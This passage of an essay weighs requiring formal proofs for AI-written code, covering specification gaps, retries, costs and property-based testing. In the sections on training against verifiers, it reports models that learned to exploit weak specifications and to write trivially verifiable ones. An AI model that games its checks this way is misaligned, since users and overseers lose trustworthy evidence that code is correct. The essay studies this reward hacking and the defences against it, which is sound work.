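An illustrative case has p = 0.3 and w = c = 0.5, where p is higher than the 10% to 20% estimated earlier for SWE-bench Verified. Of 100 test-passing programs, 70 are correct and 35 of those get a proof. If s = 0.2, six of the 30 wrong programs satisfy the specification and three of those get a proof, so 3 of the 38 accepted programs are wrong, or about 8%. If s = 0.02, the share is under 1%. If s = 1, requiring a proof discards half the programs and leaves the share at 30%.

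The formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\text{wrong accepted}}{\text{correct accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot s \cdot \frac{w}{c}$$

A prover that raises *w* and *c* equally accepts more code but does not make the accepted code more reliable. A higher ratio w/c makes it less reliable, and the ratio can be high because trivial programs that satisfy a weak specification are often easy to prove. With s = 0.2, w = 0.9 and c = 0.3, about 20% of the accepted code is wrong.

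### Accidental errors and selected ones

Hallucinated bugs look like the best case for a proof requirement, because they are accidental and so aren't chosen to fit the gaps in a specification. Suppose the precondition of `Largest` limits it to lists of under a million elements, because nobody expected longer ones. Few accidental errors affect only longer lists, so *s* stays small. But someone planting an error would make it affect only those lists, so for code chosen to exploit the gap, *s* is close to 1, however small the gap is.

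Retries alone can select for wrong programs that pass the checker, even if the model isn't trying to exploit gaps in the specification. For example, a model might face 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On an easy task, each attempt has a 50% chance of producing correct code with a proof and a 1% chance of producing wrong code with a proof. On a hard task, the model never gets the code right, but 2% of its attempts pass because of a gap in the specification. With one attempt per task, the checker accepts about 53 programs, of which 3 are wrong (6%). With up to 50 attempts per task, stopping at the first program that passes, it accepts a program for every easy task and for about 64 of the hard ones, and 40% of the accepted programs are wrong. An acceptance on the fortieth attempt is therefore weaker evidence that the code is correct than an acceptance on the first.

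Training against a verifier is worse, because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. Tan's models learned to exploit gaps in their specifications this way. Tan's detector penalised edits to the specification and statements such as `assume false`, but it could not detect a specification that was too weak from the start.

A model that also writes the specification can pass verification even more easily. The model in *Re:Form* (2025) learned to write weak specifications that the verifier accepts trivially. According to *SpecRL* (2026), this happens because an empty specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails. SpecRL therefore gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`, but this stops only the crudest cases.

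Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, freeze the specification and add an audit that overrules the verifier. Their scoring makes cheating unprofitable:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
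| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks that require both code and proof, and from 56.3% to 100% on the corresponding SWE-Proof tasks. The audit establishes only that the specification is unchanged, so these scores could still include programs that exploit a gap between the specification and the intended behavior.

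A further experiment required a patch to the repository as well as a proof. At best, 88.1% of the proofs were complete, while 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. The gap between these rates does not measure *s*, because the proofs were about a separate model of the required behaviour rather than the patch itself, but it does show how far a verification rate can be from the rate the user cares about.

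A shared misreading also raises *s* without any intent. If a fifth of the wrong programs come from a misreading that the specification repeats, *s* is at least about 0.2, even if the specification excludes every other error. That share could be large when one model writes both the program and the specification. SWE-ABS examined a set of SWE-bench patches by hand and found that the typical mistake was misunderstanding the task. So accidental errors are the best case only if someone else wrote or checked the specification and the pipeline did not search long for something that passes.

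### What advocates and sceptics say

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), the best-known advocates of proof in AI safety, argue for it in *Provably safe systems* as protection against a hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people in most fields, rather than against accidents. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, and humans would control the specification, with help from AI. Their central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, while checking a proof is easy. The checker for Metamath, a simple proof language, has about 300 lines of Python.

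If the checker is sound, this argument is right about code that violates the specification, because such code never gets a proof, whoever wrote it. Soundness is a real assumption, since Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026. But the argument doesn't address *s*. A hostile author can do no harm within the scope of a faithful specification, but can do harm through a single gap in a weak one.

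*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier derives from a specification and a mathematical model of the world. The paper cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate when a strong optimiser works against it. A less accurate specification may be enough for accidental errors.

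Tests are better at catching accidental errors than deliberate ones, so proof has the largest advantage over testing when someone may have hidden an error on purpose. Random testing will almost certainly miss an error triggered by only one particular 16-byte input, but a proof will catch it if the specification is faithful and has no gaps.

Security bugs combine the two cases. The model makes the mistake by accident, so *s* can be small, but an attacker then searches for an input that triggers it. Testing will almost never reveal an error that affects one input in a trillion, but an attacker needs only one such input. Several of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples involve security, such as a proof that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They call this specification "quite easy" to write, which seems optimistic, since it has to cover every way of getting in.

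The sceptics' main objections concern other uses of proof. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Its example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures due to bugs in the lander's own software, but the essay puts software at only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission. Hallucinated bugs are software bugs, so this argument does little to weaken the case for verifying code. One commenter objects that the essay attacks a broader claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that does not require simulating a human body.

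In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a popular Python testing library, argues that a proof based on a model of the world only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. He is still "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work.

The two sides therefore disagree less about ordinary code than you would expect from the titles. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting an addition algorithm from a neural network as Python code and proving in Dafny that it works for all numbers. He calls this a toy example. Unlike most software, addition also has a complete specification that fits on one line.

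### What proofs and specifications cost

Proofs about single functions have become cheap. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5 proved 56% of the Rust tasks at an average of $0.52 per task, or about $0.93 per finished proof. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate 13 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it took about 15 minutes per task instead of 7 and cost 2.4 times as much. Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. In the experiments by Sosso and colleagues, each Claude run that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11. The backend pipeline by Xu and colleagues cost $2.19 per API (an operation that the backend offers to other programs) and verified just over half of the test requirements.

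Verifying a whole system still takes a great deal of human attention. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents worked for 2,153 hours and produced 235 million output tokens. The researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words in total.

In the SWE-Proof experiments by Ma and colleagues, using more tokens helped mainly when the model was given a specification. Claude Opus 4.8 used about 200,000 input tokens per issue without a verifier, 438,000 when it also had to write and prove its own specification, and 376,000 when it was given one. Writing its own specification more than doubled its token use, with practically no gain in resolved issues. With a supplied specification, it resolved about 11 more issues in every hundred, using roughly 1.6 million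 more input tokens for each additional issue resolved. When the specification was supplied, requiring a proof changed the token count by less than 6%.

But someone has to write that specification. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates specifications for C programs at an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program. It compares this with the five months a manual project took to specify and verify a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. That was one demanding project, so the comparison exaggerates the saving. Specifications derived from existing code can also repeat its mistakes.

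Human review is probably the larger expense for small programs, and cheaper proofs will not reduce it. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, the seven minutes that reviewers spent on each VeriContest problem cost $7, while the median proof in the Rust-Prover run cost $1.20.

Maintaining a proof adds to the effort, sometimes even when nobody changes the code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) returned to a program he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada. The program was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days. An AI agent did it in about an hour, then reduced the time limit the proof needed from 600 seconds to 120. This is a single case, and Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells the tools. It was also an easy kind of maintenance, since the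 specification stayed the same. If the requirements change, someone has to revise and review the specification, and a changed postcondition can break the proofs of every function that relies on it.

### Testing against the same specification

A specification is also useful without a proof, because a property-based testing tool can check the code against it on random inputs. Suppose the tool tests the two postconditions of `Largest` on lists of one to ten integers, with every length equally likely and each number equally likely to be positive or negative. About one list in ten contains only negative numbers, so a run of a hundred tests misses the bug about once in 37,000 runs. Catching this bug depends on having the specification, and a proof would add almost nothing.

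The overflow in Java's binary search occurs only with arrays of more than a billion elements. No ordinary test generator produces an array that large, but a verifier that models fixed-size integers has to consider that case.

The model can also include property-based tests. Suppose they catch 90% of the wrong programs that violate the specification and reject no correct ones, with the other values unchanged. The table gives the share of accepted code that is wrong.

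| *s* | Property-based tests | Proof requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

The tests accept all 70 correct programs, but the proof requirement accepts only 35. With a mediocre specification, losing half of the correct programs is a large sacrifice for reducing the error rate from 10.7% to 7.9%. With a good specification, the proof requirement cuts the error rate to about a sixth. It is therefore usually more effective to work on the specification first, and on proofs once the specification is sound.

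The cost of a bug matters too. At s = 0.02, about three in every hundred programs are wrong and pass the tests but would have been stopped by a proof requirement. If requiring a proof costs an extra $50 per program, including the time people spend on correct code that the requirement rejects, it pays for itself when the average bug costs more than about $1,700. The $50 is a guess, but the calculation shows why the same requirement can make sense for a payment system and not for an internal report.

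The 90% is also an assumption, and there is little evidence to replace it. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) comes close to a direct comparison by running both verification and testing tools on model-written contracts for 31 real Python bugs. CrossHair, which uses a solver to search for inputs that break a contract, found 14 of the 19 bugs it could handle. With contracts that included preconditions, the verifier found 9 to 11 more bugs than with the postcondition-only method of Endres and colleagues, mainly because those contracts more often held for correct code.

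Property-based testing by agents also has a good record. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer properties of Python packages from their code and documentation. They judged 56% of its bug reports valid, and 86% of the 21 it ranked highest. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) extended the approach to compilers, databases and other systems, and found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed. Most of the reported bugs were wrong results, which a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss. On compilers, though, a specialised fuzzer found 23 crashes and the agent only 4, with none in common. Some documented properties were also hard to test because the program's output does not show whether they hold.

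This is a reason to use several methods. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a much smaller study of 16 HumanEval problems, and recommends combining property-based tests with ordinary examples.

Heavier formal methods are worth using only if their benefits justify their higher cost. *Specula* (2026) has a model describe a system in the specification language TLA+, then searches that description's possible states for violations. Across 48 systems, the median cost was $57 and the median time was 3.7 hours. On five of those systems, Specula cost 4.8 to 37 times as much as a plain agent. None of these studies compares a proof requirement with a testing tool on the same model-written code and with the same budget, so it remains uncertain how their value compares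 at equal effort.

Teams can also combine proof and testing. The tool by Huang and colleagues turned a failed proof into a runnable test in under half a second on average. A team that writes contracts for testing has already done much of the specification work for a later proof.

### Which code suits a proof requirement

A proof is most worth requiring when the specification is much simpler than the code. The specification for a fast function can be a slow but obvious version of it, as in the "Fibfib" example, and the specification for a compressor can be that decompression returns the original data. Translating a program from C to Rust, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, also comes with a specification, because the new program has to behave like the old one. They caution that equivalence is harder to define when the two programs have very different structures. Their more ambitious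 idea is to replace old software with verified versions free of its bugs. The old program's behavior can't serve as the specification there, so someone must first work out what the program was supposed to do.

Parsers, access checks, cryptographic routines and the parts of a payment system that move money are also good candidates for proof, because attackers look for rare inputs in such code and mistakes can do serious harm. A proof requirement is more worthwhile when the requirements change slowly but the code changes often, for instance because developers keep making it faster, since they can reuse the same reviewed specification for every new version. If the code is a library with many users, more people benefit from the same work.

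Requiring a proof is a poor fit for code whose results people can judge only by looking at them, such as a page layout or a ranking of search results. It is also a poor fit for prototypes, because their specifications would be out of date within days. Code that mainly connects a database, a cache and other services may be easy to specify, but a proof about it would rest mostly on assumptions about those services. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends types and property-based tests for much of this code and verification only for selected parts.

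Many programs contain both kinds of code. In an online shop, for example, a team could require a proof that no order is charged twice and that no refund exceeds the payment. It could then test the connection to the payment provider with simulated failures and have a person look at the checkout page.
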